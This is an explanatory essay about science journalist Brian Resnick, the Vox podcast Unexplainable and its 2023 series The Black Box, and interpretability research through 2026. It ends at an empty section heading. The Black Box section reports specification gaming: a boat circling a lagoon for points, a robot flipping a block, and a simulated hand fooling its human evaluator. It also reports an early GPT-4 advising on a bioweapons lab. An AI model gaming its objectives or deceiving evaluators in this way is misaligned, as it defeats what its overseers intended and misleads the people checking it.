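# Brian Resnick, the podcast Unexplainable, and AI as an open scientific question

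## The premise of Unexplainable and Resnick's own writing on AI

Brian Resnick is a science journalist who co-created *Unexplainable*, a podcast from the American news site Vox about questions that science has not answered. He worked at Vox as a reporter and later as science and health editor, and he co-edited the show. The podcast started in March 2021, and most of its stories come from physics, biology and medicine. In July 2023 it ran a two-episode series on artificial intelligence called *The Black Box*, which Resnick's colleague Noam Hassenfeld reported and Resnick helped edit. Resnick had written about AI as early as 2017.

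Nearly all the AI in these stories is machine learning, which means building software by adjusting it to fit data instead of writing its rules by hand. To make a program that finds dogs in photographs, an engineer runs it on many photographs and adjusts its internal numbers until its answers are right, without writing down what a dog looks like. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are machine-learning systems trained to predict text.

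How a journalist frames a story about AI, meaning what they choose to make it about, determines which facts it includes and what conclusion they suggest. Some reporters treat AI as a technology that somebody already understands, and cover only its uses and effects. Others treat it as an open question, one that researchers can state and investigate but have not yet answered. *Unexplainable* is a show about open questions, but it is less clear whether Resnick's own articles on AI take the same approach.

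### From the news desk to the unknown

Resnick came to science from general news. His speaker's biography for the 2017 World Conference of Science Journalists, WCSJ2017's *Brian Resnick*, lists a year writing and editing for The Atlantic's website, then three years at National Journal, a Washington politics magazine, where his jobs included home page editor and staff correspondent. At Vox, according to the biography, he was trying to answer the question "How can we use scientific findings to help us think ..." The question assumes that the findings exist and that the journalist's job is to apply them, which is close to the reverse of the podcast's starting point.

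He was also interested in how science goes wrong. In June 2018 he discussed science journalism on the podcast Everything Hertz, and the radio programme Science Friday lists him on a segment about how hard scientists find it to admit mistakes.

Resnick covered psychology, space, medicine and the environment at Vox. His Vox author page, *Brian Resnick*, credits him, as co-editor, with "shaping the editorial direction" of *Unexplainable*, but it is an employer's biography and does not show how the team divided the work. Aspen Ideas Festival's *Noam Hassenfeld* describes Hassenfeld as a co-creator too, and as the show's host and composer. So Resnick had a large but shared say in what kind of show it was.

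He has since left Vox, which now calls him its former science and health editor. Vox's newsletter for the show still included him on the team in about April 2024. Podchaser's *Unexplainable Creators & Guests*, a page in a podcast directory, lists him as currently an editorial manager at Science magazine, but the entry is undated and weak evidence by itself. StationLM's *Brian Resnick*, a set of machine-made episode summaries, still names him as co-creator of the podcast in an episode from May 2026.

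### The premise

Resnick introduced the show in an essay that Vox published on 10 March 2021. He wrote that unknowns come in "many shades" and gave two quite different examples.

One was dark matter, the unseen stuff that astronomers believe outweighs ordinary matter about five to one. Researchers see its effects but do not know what it is. The other was the robot nose. Engineers are building useful machines that detect smells, inspired by a human sense that scientists do not yet fully understand.

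The robot nose is the more useful example for thinking about AI because it shows that a technology can work even when the related science is incomplete. The match is only partial, since the human nose is the part that remains unexplained. *The Black Box* would later take up the stranger claim that a machine people built is itself unexplained.

For Resnick, asking a question implies some optimism that an answer exists. He returned to this idea in a March 2024 Vox list of 17 scientific mysteries, where he described science as narrowing the gap between people's questions and the tools and know-how they have to answer them. On this view, an unanswered question is work in progress, and somebody can usually say what instrument or experiment would help, even if nobody has it yet.

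Some of Resnick's own examples don't fit that optimism well. The 2024 list includes the question of how to define life, and he quotes the science writer Carl Zimmer saying that some people think no definition is possible. It also includes the question of whether animals grieve, and he reports that some scientists doubt anyone can know an animal's inner life at all. A third entry is about endometriosis, which doctors understand poorly partly because research on it has had so little funding. Better instruments would not help define life, and they might not be enough for the other two. The optimism is best read as Resnick's attitude toward the questions, since he plainly did not choose them by it.

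He also wanted the show to foster intellectual humility, a readiness to accept that one's beliefs may be wrong or incomplete. A weekly programme about what scientists do not know could lead its audience to think that scientists know nothing, and then to believe whatever they like. Resnick addressed this risk in the launch essay and again in 2024, when he used gravity as an example. No one doubts that gravity exists, but physicists have good reason to think that part of the explanation is missing. He also quoted the line "Whatever we know is provisional," which the Yale physicist Priya Natarajan said of her work on dark matter in the show's first episode.

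The gravity example is useful because it distinguishes being sure that something happens from being able to explain it, which people often confuse. The same distinction applies to software. An engineer who has watched a program translate Greek into French thousands of times can be certain that it does so and still not know how.

### Word associations, 2017

Resnick's 2017 article was about a case where researchers could explain quite a lot. It covered *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, a study published in Science that year by Aylin Caliskan, then a postdoctoral researcher at Princeton, with Joanna Bryson of the University of Bath and Arvind Narayanan, also of Princeton. They asked whether a machine-learning program that processes ordinary text picks up the prejudices of the people who wrote it.

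The researchers borrowed their method from psychology. In the Implicit Association Test, a person sorts words into categories while a computer times the responses. Someone who pairs "male" with "engineer" faster than "woman" with "engineer" presumably associates the second pair less closely. A program has no comparable response time, so the researchers measured distance instead.

The distances came from a word embedding, which represents each word as a long list of numbers computed from the words that tend to surround it. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar lists. Caliskan and her co-authors used a popular embedding that other people had already made from a standard collection of web text, so their result applied to a tool then in wide use.

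Princeton Alumni Weekly gives the name of their procedure, the word-embedding association test. It starts with two groups of words to compare, say European American names and African American names, and two groups of attributes, say pleasant words ($A$) and unpleasant words ($B$). For each name $w$ the researchers computed a score:

$$s(w,A,B) = \text{mean}_{a \in A}\,\cos(w,a) - \text{mean}_{b \in B}\,\cos(w,b)$$

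Here $\cos$ is the cosine of the angle between two words' lists of numbers, pictured as arrows. It is 1 when the arrows point the same way and falls as the angle between them grows. A positive score means a name is closer to the pleasant words than to the unpleasant ones. The researchers compared the scores of the two groups of names. To check that the gap was not due to chance, they reshuffled the names between the groups and counted how often a random split gave a gap as large.

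The associations matched eight common results from the human test. European American names were closer to pleasant words than African American names were. Female names were closer to words about family, and male terms were closer to mathematics and science, while female terms were closer to the arts. Some of the human biases the team reproduced were morally neutral, such as a preference for flowers over insects. This makes the problem harder to fix, because the statistics that carry the prejudice also carry a lot of harmless knowledge about what words mean.

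The draft that the team circulated a year earlier, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016), had a bolder title than the paper Science published, which dropped the word "necessarily". Results from one embedding, however popular, can show that ordinary text is enough to produce such biases, but not that every program built from text must have them.

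Part of Resnick's version for general readers survives in *Open thread for night owls* (2017), a post on the political blog Daily Kos that quoted three paragraphs of it within days of the study. He compared the program to a child who builds a vocabulary from how often terms appear together. The comparison is fair but slightly loose, because two words can end up close in an embedding without ever appearing side by side, provided they appear in similar contexts. He also mentioned that psychologists have doubts about the reliability of the Implicit Association Test in humans, and suggested that it might suit computers better because a computer gives the same answer every time. Computers do give repeatable scores, but a good test should also predict something about how a system built on the embedding will treat people. Narayanan told IEEE Spectrum, in *AI learns gender and racial biases from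 language*, that he worried such systems would reflect human biases back at their users and so help to perpetuate them.

Resnick's explanation for the bias was that "people on the internet say awful things." The article thus traces a surprising behaviour to a known cause, which lies in the text, outside the program. The program was also fairly simple by later standards. An embedding of this kind gives every word one fixed list of numbers that a researcher can look up and compare with any other, whereas a large language model computes new numbers for a word each time, depending on the sentence around it.

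### Risk scores and faces, 2019

Two years later, Resnick returned to the subject after a political dispute. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a newly elected member of Congress, had said at a Martin Luther King Jr. Day event that algorithms rest on human assumptions and that "if you don't fix the bias, then you are just automating the bias." The Daily Wire, a conservative site, mocked her. Vox's *Yes, artificial intelligence can be racist* (2019) took her side and explained why. (The copy in the AI Incident Database, a public archive of harms involving AI, omits the byline, but the writer recalls interviewing Caliskan in 2017, which fits Resnick.) The article is a good example of the job he had described in his conference biography, because it checks a disputed political remark against the research.

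His main example was the risk score, an estimate of how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Judges in many American courts see these scores and may use them when setting bail or deciding whether someone goes free. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica investigated one scoring program and found that it rated black people as higher risks than white people. Resnick explained, much as he had in 2017, that the program drew on incarceration data from a justice system that had treated black Americans unfairly, so it repeated that unfairness while appearing neutral.

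In the second, odder case, researchers in China applied machine learning to driver's licence photographs and claimed that their program could identify criminals with 89.5 percent accuracy. Many experts were extremely sceptical. Resnick asked which features the program was picking up, and wrote that "it can be hard to know". He suggested that it might be responding to the looks of ethnic groups that the justice system discriminates against, or to the marks that a poor upbringing can leave on a face.

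The accuracy figure does not show what the program was responding to. If courts convict poor people more often, a program that detects signs of poverty will score well at "detecting criminals". So will a program that detects ethnicity in a country where police single out a minority. A high score is compatible with every explanation Resnick listed, so telling them apart would take further investigation.

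This passage comes closer to *Unexplainable* than anything else in the two articles. Resnick also made the point in general terms, writing that a machine-learning program "doesn't always make clear how it has solved the problem." But he gave it only half a sentence, before warning that programs can develop stereotypes without anyone noticing. Because his subject was bias, he needed facts about training data and the people the programs affected. He discussed what goes on inside the program only where it made bias harder to catch.

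The two cases also involve different kinds of ignorance, which the article does not separate. Northpointe, the company behind the risk scores, kept its formula private, so outsiders could not check a calculation that the company could have disclosed. The face program's developers might have been unable to name the features it relied on even if they had wanted to. Only the face program raises an open question in the podcast's sense, because a court order could have revealed Northpointe's formula.

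Resnick probably wrote other pieces that touched on AI in this period. In the 2019 article he quotes a 2017 interview with Alexander Todorov, a Princeton psychologist who studies how people perceive faces, about a disputed paper that used machine learning to predict sexual orientation from photographs. Todorov said the data matter as much as the algorithm. Judging by these articles, Resnick had a steady interest in what machine learning does with human prejudice, and a smaller one in why its results can be hard to interpret.

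### How often AI made the list

If AI had been central to how Resnick thought about the unknown, it should appear in his lists of mysteries. Vox's index page for *Unexplainable* includes his lists about animals, the oceans and life on Earth, and one about pregnancy and parenting that he wrote with his colleague Byrd Pinkerton. Those subjects left little room for AI, but two other lists were general, so they are a better test.

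In September 2023, two months after *The Black Box*, Resnick published "10 of the biggest — and smallest — scientific mysteries", which mentions AI in one clause at the end. The list of 17 mysteries published in March 2024 does not include AI. It ranges from what the universe is made of to whether anything is still alive in the 96 bags of waste that Apollo astronauts left on the moon.

The fifteenth entry on the list is about whether perfect internet encryption is possible, since growing computing power might one day break the encryption that protects private data. Resnick had therefore not ruled out questions about computers, but he left off one about AI that was available from his own show.

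Leaving AI off the 2024 list does not mean that Resnick thought researchers understood it. He introduced the list as some of the questions that "astounded us the most", which is a matter of taste, and a list like that also directs readers to old episodes. But the omission does count against the idea that he has a special mission as a journalist to present AI as a scientific mystery. On the show's index page, the article about scientists being unable to explain the AI they build has Hassenfeld's byline.

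Resnick noted in print how little anyone could explain about AI in 2019, two years before *Unexplainable* existed, so the show's premise can't have led him to notice it. At most, the premise explains why the point grew from half a sentence in an article on bias into the subject of a series. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 could also explain that, since by the following summer a science podcast hardly needed a special interest in the unknown to find AI worth two episodes.

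## The Black Box: how the show presented AI in 2023

*Unexplainable* released the first episode of *The Black Box* on 12 July 2023 and the second a week later. Noam Hassenfeld reported, produced and hosted both episodes and composed their music, and Brian Resnick and Katherine Wells edited them. The credits for part one, which also list two colleagues who helped with the editing, come from Hassenfeld's *We don't know how AI works* (2023), a rerun that September on Vox's daily news podcast. Part two, Hassenfeld's *The Black Box* (2023), has nearly the same credits.

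An editor on a show like this normally goes over script drafts with the reporter, questions weak claims and suggests cuts, so Resnick shares responsibility for what the series argued. But the credit does not show whether he suggested the subject, picked a guest or wrote a line, or which of the show's two editors asked for any particular change.

Much of the material was older than the series. Sam Bowman, an AI researcher Hassenfeld interviewed for it, had discussed the same mystery five weeks earlier in the What's Your Problem? podcast episode *The Mystery at the Heart of ChatGPT* (2023). The boat race in part two dates from 2016. The show mostly added the selection of material and the argument that connects it, and editors often help with both.

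### Looking inside ChatGPT

Bowman was a professor at New York University and a researcher at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Hassenfeld (2023) published an edited version of his conversation with Bowman, *Even the scientists who build AI can't tell you how it works*, to accompany the series.

Bowman began with what researchers do know. Engineers feed a model text from the web, one word at a time. After each word, the model guesses the next one by giving each candidate a probability, perhaps 20 percent for "the" and 20 percent for "of". The training process then makes the word that actually follows more likely next time. After months of this, the engineers have an expensive autocomplete tool. They turn it into an assistant mainly through reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding some results over others. Test users vote replies up or down, and further training makes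 the popular kind of reply more likely.

Bowman could explain how people make such a system, but not how the finished system gets from a question to an answer. He told Hassenfeld that anyone who looks inside sees "millions of numbers flipping around a few hundred times a second." With tiny exceptions, researchers could not match those numbers to concepts or rules of reasoning. People call AI a black box because they can see its inputs and outputs but cannot explain its inner workings.

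He compared this with Deep Blue, IBM's chess program. A programmer can point to a piece of Deep Blue's code and say that it works out what could happen seven moves ahead. Somebody can describe each part's job in a few sentences. Nobody designed the parts of a language model that way. Bowman likened its makers to gardeners who grow an ornamental hedge from seed and clip it into shape without understanding its biology.

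The article's headline is blunter than the interview. "How it works" could mean either the training or the computation that training produces, and Bowman explained the first in three paragraphs but couldn't explain the second. The narrower claim, that the computation isn't understood, has lasted. In September 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that AI's makers still admitted they did not fully understand their systems.

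The other big unknown for Bowman was how to control these systems. Researchers steer them almost entirely by trial and error, he said, and cannot foresee what a bigger one will be able to do. A small model learns that a full stop tends to come before a capital letter. If engineers run the same code for longer, on more computers and more data, the model starts to rhyme or write programs, although nobody designed it to. A lab that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a new model can expect it to do more than the last one, but cannot predict which new abilities it will have.

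Sometimes the new ability is unwanted. According to Bowman, an early version of GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, could guide an amateur fairly well through building a biological weapons lab. OpenAI spent months training the model not to do this.

That story is hard to reconcile with his claim that the only way to tell whether a nudge has worked is to release a system and watch. OpenAI caught the weapons problem before release because people thought of the danger and tested for it, and they did not need to explain the model's numbers to do so. This matters for part two, where the case for regulation depends on whether anyone can check a system that nobody understands.

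Hassenfeld also asked about interpretability, research into what happens inside a trained AI system. Bowman described one group of researchers trying to work out what the numbers in existing systems mean, and another trying to build systems in which every part has a meaning from the start. Both groups were finding this extremely hard, partly because these networks have hundreds of billions of connections. He said that even if one person could make sense of a small piece in a few hours, understanding a whole network would take everyone on Earth.

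Part one also used the board game Go as an example of an AI system baffling people by playing well. AlphaGo learned from more than 30 million moves by expert players and from millions of games against itself, according to Founding Fuel's *As machines become more intelligent they also become unpredictable*. In March 2016 it played Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Its 37th move in the second game turned out to be pivotal, but it was so odd that one commentator thought it was a mistake, and Lee took nearly fifteen minutes to reply.

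In part two, Hassenfeld returned to AlphaGo as a warning about trust. People who have seen an AI's strange advice work may keep following it because they assume it is based on something they have missed. This is fairly safe in Go, where the rules settle who won and nobody gets hurt. Alan Winfield, a researcher quoted in Scientific American, draws the same contrast with a driverless car. After a serious accident, he says, no investigator would accept that nobody understands why the car did what it did.

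### The boat in the lagoon

Part two opens with film clips of murderous computers. Hassenfeld said researchers were seriously worried about something more likely and stranger than these, and he told the story of a boat in a video game called CoastRunners.

The original account is OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei. OpenAI was using CoastRunners in an internal benchmark for reinforcement learning on racing games. People who play it try to finish the course quickly, ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and no direct reward for progress around it. The researchers assumed that a high score would mean good racing, so they trained the program to get one.

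The program found an isolated lagoon with three targets that reappeared shortly after a boat hit them. It learned to turn in a large circle, timing each lap to arrive just as the targets came back. This let it collect the same three targets repeatedly instead of racing to the finish and collecting only those along the way. Although the boat kept catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

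Hassenfeld played a recording of Amodei, by then the head of Anthropic, telling this story at a think tank. Amodei said there was nothing wrong with the behavior as a solution to the mathematical problem of getting the most points. But nobody would want a passenger ferry to act like that.

Hassenfeld used the boat to introduce the alignment problem, the difficulty of making an AI system do what its designers want, in the way they want. Researchers call what the boat did specification gaming, which means meeting the literal terms of a goal without doing what people intended. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a collection of around 60 examples. In one, engineers wanted a robot to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and rewarded it according to the height of the red block's underside. The robot earned the reward by flipping the red block over instead of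 stacking it.

Krakovna and her co-authors also help to connect the boat with Go. They put AlphaGo's 37th move and the flipped block on one spectrum, because in both cases a program found a surprising way to meet its stated goal. Whether the surprise is welcome depends on whether the goal captures what people want, and the researchers knew of no objective way to separate welcome surprises from unwelcome ones. Kelsey Piper, a Vox reporter whom Hassenfeld interviewed for both episodes, made a similar point in part two. A brilliant move in a game just wins the game, she said, but in the real world it may bring side effects and risks that nobody has thought to evaluate.

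But the boat is a poor example of a black box. Amodei worked out what had happened by watching the boat and checking how the game awarded points, without interpreting any number inside the program. A program he understood completely could have done the same thing if told to maximise the same score. The boat's designers had asked for the wrong result, which is a different problem from the one in part one, where people cannot explain how a system gets its results. A listener could easily come away thinking that better interpretability would have kept the boat on course.

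The example was also six and a half years old, though Hassenfeld placed it "a couple years ago", and it involved a program that played a game, not a language model. Teachers still use it, as in Broadview Press' *Case Study* (2025), because it makes the problem easy to see. But it offers little evidence of how often systems like ChatGPT fail in this way.

### Amazon's hiring tool

Hassenfeld and Piper used an example from Amazon to show that the problem exists outside games. From 2014, a team at the company built programs to review job applicants' résumés and give each applicant between one and five stars, Dastin reported for Reuters in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (2018). Amazon trained the tool on ten years of résumés to find patterns that marked out strong candidates. Because the company had mostly preferred men, the tool learned to mark down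 résumés containing the word "women's", as in captain of a women's chess club. According to Goodman's *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, it also put graduates of certain women's colleges at a disadvantage, presumably because few of Amazon's existing engineers had gone there.

This part of the series is closest to Resnick's own articles, which explained in 2017 and 2019 how programs pick up prejudice from their data. By 2023, though, many journalists were giving that explanation, and in the series Piper and Hassenfeld gave it.

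Hassenfeld compared Amazon's mistake with OpenAI's. OpenAI wanted a boat that raced well but rewarded it for scoring points. Amazon wanted good employees, but its tool looked for people like those the company had already favoured. In both cases the designers used a faulty stand-in for what they wanted.

However, the boat did something that hardly any human player would do, while the hiring tool copied human behaviour too faithfully. One remedy OpenAI suggested for the boat was to have the program imitate human players, since most of them would try to finish the race. But Amazon's tool got its bias by learning from human choices. Asking people to judge the results can fail too. Krakovna and her co-authors describe a simulated hand that learned to hover between the camera and an object, which fooled the human evaluator into thinking it had grasped the object.

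Hassenfeld said that Amazon only ever tested the tool, and that it took the AI out of its process when it discovered the bias. He left out Amazon's attempt to fix the tool. Amazon learned of the problem in 2015 and edited the tool to treat the offending terms as neutral, according to Privacy International's *After three years, Amazon stopped using an AI-based hiring tool*. It abandoned the tool by early 2017 because it could not be sure that the program wouldn't find other ways to discriminate. The attempted fix would have linked the two episodes more strongly than the boat does. The faulty stand-in caused the bias, and Amazon could not tell whether its fix had worked because nobody could fully check what the program had learned.

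The tool may also have been useless. Arab News' reprint of the Reuters report (2018) says the tool was returning results almost at random when Amazon shut the project down. Fixing the bias alone would not have given the company a good way to choose engineers.

### From not knowing to slowing down

After the advertising break in part two, Hassenfeld listed what he thought he had established so far. With the conclusion added, the argument goes roughly like this:

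1. Engineers often fail to account for everything that matters when they build an AI system.
2. They often cannot explain why the system does what it does, which makes it hard to predict.
3. Companies, financial institutions and armed forces are racing to use such systems for important decisions anyway.
4. So society should slow AI down, regulate it, or at least stay sceptical.

The first premise has the best support. In the boat and Lego block examples, specialists got a simple goal wrong under laboratory conditions, and the real world has many more details to overlook. Krakovna and her co-authors expected specifying goals correctly to get harder as systems improved, because a better program is more likely to find a loophole.

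Hassenfeld qualified the second premise by saying that engineers don't always understand their inventions when they first design them, a point close to the one Resnick had made with the robot nose in his launch essay. He answered that AI researchers often can't predict what they will get or steer it well. So the argument depends on prediction, and people can often predict things they can't explain. Martin Wattenberg, a Harvard researcher quoted in Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* (2025), said that a tomato seed gives you a tomato plant, but you may still have no idea how the plant works. Bowman's observation that bigger models gain abilities nobody planned is therefore better evidence for this premise than the millions of numbers are.

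For the third premise, Hassenfeld relied mostly on Piper's reasoning about incentives. AI can screen thousands of applicants more cheaply than people can, so a company might decide the savings are worth an occasional disaster. Firms that automate their decisions may then undercut those that don't, and armed forces similarly fear falling behind. This is plausible, but much of it was still a forecast in 2023. Hassenfeld often described institutions as "considering" or researching such uses, and he noted that investors were subsidising the low prices. His most alarming case was a Turkish drone that, according to a UN panel, may have killed soldiers in Libya without a human ordering it to fire. He also said that ChatGPT reached a million users in five days, but that figure measures how quickly people tried it, not how many institutions let it make decisions.

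Just before the break, Piper said that policy and regulation should change so that people don't have to learn from "a horrible disaster." The rest of the series was mostly about what to do, and its main guest was Sigal Samuel, who covered the ethics of AI for Vox. She doubted that interpretability would be an easy solution, because the complexity that makes a system powerful may also make it hard to interpret. She also had doubts about using one AI to monitor another, since somebody would still have to check the monitor. She preferred the approach of the European Union, which was then working on rules that would make companies prove their products safe in high-risk areas. She asked why AI shouldn't need approval before it is sold, as medicines do.

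Hassenfeld replied that drug regulators have clinical trials, whereas AI researchers often find out what a system can do only after its release, so it might be impossible to prove to a regulator that the system was safe. The objection is a good one, but tests can still show that a system is dangerous, even when nobody can explain how it works. Amazon found its tool's bias during testing, and OpenAI found GPT-4's weapons advice before release. Passing such tests does not prove that a system is safe, which is why Amazon gave up on its tool. If Hassenfeld was right, a law that demanded proof of safety would keep AI out of all high-risk uses.

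Samuel wanted to slow AI development rather than stop it. When Hassenfeld raised a researcher's call in Time magazine to shut AI research down indefinitely, Samuel replied that a ban would give up possible cures, new drugs and economic growth that might reduce poverty. Developers could instead stop making AI more powerful for a few years, or continue their research but hold back commercial release. Hassenfeld added that governments could restrict the supply of computer chips or give more money to academic researchers. Samuel cited human cloning, which societies have mostly decided against, to show that restraint was possible.

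A slowdown helps only if people use the extra time to learn something. If interpretability has built-in limits, as Samuel suspected, a pause of a few years might not make the systems much easier to understand. Holding back release would also cut off a source of knowledge, because by Hassenfeld's account researchers learned much of what ChatGPT could do after its public release. Better testing before release could make up for some of that loss, but the episode spends little time on who would develop the tests or how.

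Someone could also accept the first three premises and reject the conclusion. They might argue for releasing AI quickly where mistakes do little harm, so that people discover the problems early. Researchers' ignorance supports a slowdown only if one also accepts that, when harm could be serious and hard to foresee, whoever wants to deploy a technology must justify it first. Samuel defended a similar principle when she compared AI with medicines and accused technology companies of running mass experiments on society. That view is reasonable, but it is a judgement about who should bear a risk, and evidence about what researchers don't know can't settle it. No guest in part two disagreed with it. The two main interviewees were Hassenfeld's colleagues at Vox, and both wanted stronger regulation.

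Hassenfeld's conclusion was milder than theirs. He hoped that companies, research institutions and governments would "at the very least stay skeptical", and he ended by asking whether the risks were worth it. This is close to the intellectual humility Resnick had wanted the show to encourage, but it is hard to reconcile with Piper's account of competition. If a company that hesitates loses business to rivals that don't, asking it to be sceptical will change little unless its rivals have to slow down too.

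## What is not understood about AI, and what has been learned since

"Nobody understands AI" can mean at least four things: that nobody knows why training works, which computation leads a model to a particular answer, what a future model will be able to do, or how a model will behave in situations its developers never tried. People who repeat the phrase seldom say which they mean. Since *The Black Box*, researchers have learned most about the computations that lead models to particular answers.

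### Why training works

The training procedure itself is well known, as Bowman's account showed. The numbers it adjusts, called parameters, start out random, according to Quanta Magazine.

It is harder to explain why training produces a model that can handle examples that were not in its training data. *Large language models can do jaw-dropping things. But nobody knows exactly why* (MIT Technology Review, 2024) describes how two OpenAI researchers, Yuri Burda and Harri Edwards, tried to teach small models to add. The models memorised the sums in their training data and failed on new ones. Burda and Edwards then accidentally left some runs going for days instead of hours and found that a model had learned to add, though they had no theory that predicted longer training would help.

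Large models also seem to break a rule of classical statistics, which holds that a model with too many parameters will fit its training data too closely and do worse on new data. In 2018 Mikhail Belkin and colleagues found that as some models grew, their errors fell, rose and then fell again. Researchers disagree about how much there is to explain. Alicia Curth and colleagues think this pattern is an illusion that comes from using the number of parameters to measure a model's complexity, and argue that classical statistics may work fine with a better measure.

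With a good theory, an engineer could predict how much data and training a network needs to add numbers it hasn't seen. Such a theory still seems some way off. CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026) argues in *Slouching Towards Interpretability* that it is hard to explain how training forms a circuit (roughly, a part of a network that does one job) because researchers lack even a clear definition of one.

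### Which computation gives the answer

One objection to calling AI a black box is that the mathematics is fully known, since anyone who has a network's parameters can repeat every step of its arithmetic. Anthropic accepted this in 2023, writing that "we understand the math of the trained network exactly", but added that researchers did not know why those operations led to the behaviour they saw.

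Suppose someone asks a model how many legs the animal that spins webs has. A patient person could do all the model's multiplications by hand, arrive at "8", and still not know whether the model had identified a spider along the way or just linked webs with the number eight.

In a personal blog post, *The Model, the Mind, and the Brain*, Henry (2026) makes a related distinction between being unable to look inside a system and not yet fully understanding what is there. Biologists have had the complete wiring diagram of a worm with 302 neurons since the 1980s, and they still argue about what it does. Likewise, anyone who had the model could see the millions of numbers that Bowman described to Hassenfeld, but nobody could say what most of them meant.

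Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, put the spider question to Anthropic's Claude models. A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer it has a long list of numbers for every word or part of a word. The researchers wanted to find patterns in those lists that make the model more likely to say a particular word, either immediately or later on. Using a thousand ordinary prompts, they measured how a small change to the list at one layer affects the list at the final layer, and averaged the results:

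$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the list at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ in the text, $t'$ is the same position or a later one, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over positions and prompts. Multiplying a list by $J_\ell$ estimates what the list will contribute to the final layer, and the model's usual output step turns that estimate into a ranking of words. The team calls this tool the Jacobian lens, after the mathematical name for a table of such rates of change.

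Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the model's middle layers, though the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers measured how strongly the "spider" and "ant" patterns were present. When they swapped the two amounts and left everything else alone, the model's top answer changed from 8 to 6.

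The exchange matters more than the reading because changing "spider" changed the answer. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a plain summary of the study, compares the alternative, in which the change would have no effect, to a scoreboard, which tracks a game without affecting who wins.

There was still another possible explanation, because the "spider" pattern might have contained some information about the number 8. To check this, the researchers swapped the answers directly and compared the layers at which each kind of swap worked. Swapping the unspoken middle step took effect about 17 percent earlier in the network than swapping the answers, so the model seems to have used that step before it computed the answer.

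They repeated the test on 50 two-step questions like this. The swap produced the expected new answer 54 percent of the time in Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, and 70 percent in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Some failures may occur because the lens cannot pick out concepts that have no single-word name. It also sometimes gives words that nobody can make sense of.

Much of what a model does seems to bypass these patterns. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French" while the model was processing a Spanish passage, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author in the passage's language. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The lens can help explain how a model works out a fact in two steps, but it explains much less about how the model writes a sentence.

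*J-Space* (2026), an article on the AI site Hugging Face, independently confirmed the reading, though not the swap, on a different model, a small open one from Google. It applied the lens and found "spiders" at the top of the list in layers 22 to 24 of 34.

Interpretability needs checks like these because its methods can find meaning where there is none. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a neuroscience experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard analyses found activity that seemed to track the people's emotions. According to the paper, several popular interpretability methods similarly give plausible explanations of networks with random parameters, which have learned nothing. A sound explanation of an answer should therefore fail on a random network, and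 it should predict what happens when someone changes the part it describes. The spider explanation passed the second test in most cases on the larger models.

### Single neurons

The 2026 work on neurons concerns smaller parts of a network, the units that each combine many incoming numbers into one. Researchers had largely given up on interpreting neurons individually because many seemed to respond to unrelated things. The best-known example, in an image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Many researchers instead trained a second model to separate these mixed responses. In 2023, a project at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7 percent of a language model's neurons, even by its most generous measure.

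Nick Cammarata, who started that project and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, has changed his mind. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), he counted each neuron's positive and negative outputs separately and estimated that roughly 90 percent of neurons in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main job. About 7 percent have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand 2 to 4 percent. He thinks many apparently mixed neurons grew from a single idea during training. One first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

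The models, tools and standards all changed between the 1.7 and 90 percent figures, so the jump is less dramatic than it looks. Cammarata calls his view a working hypothesis based on preliminary audits, and says the number depends on what one counts as a single job. But other results support his view. Months earlier, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had found that they could trace a computation through about as few neurons as learned features, the units that those second models provide.

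Cammarata's colleagues then tested the idea more formally on another Qwen model. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activity at each step, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9 percent. They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron they studied. Using only the description, another model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy. Some neurons were still truly mixed.

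In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic studied both what activates a neuron and what it adds to the model's output. One neuron responds to questions about a password-cracking tool and the author of a Gospel. The questions seem unrelated, but the tool is called John the Ripper and the author is John, and the neuron adds "John" in both cases. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. A single fact usually involves many neurons, but most of them represent something related to that fact.

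Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind disputes the stronger claim, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher ...* (2026). *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports tests of 23 open models, in which bigger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each word but a larger number. The largest model in Google's Gemma 3 family needs about twenty times as many as the smallest. Even if every one of those neurons has a readable label, someone still has to work out how they combine. The same point about multiplications answers the mathematics objection.

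Neurons already have some practical use. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used them to steer the behaviour of open models about as well as trained methods can. But neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained for the job.

### What a new model will do

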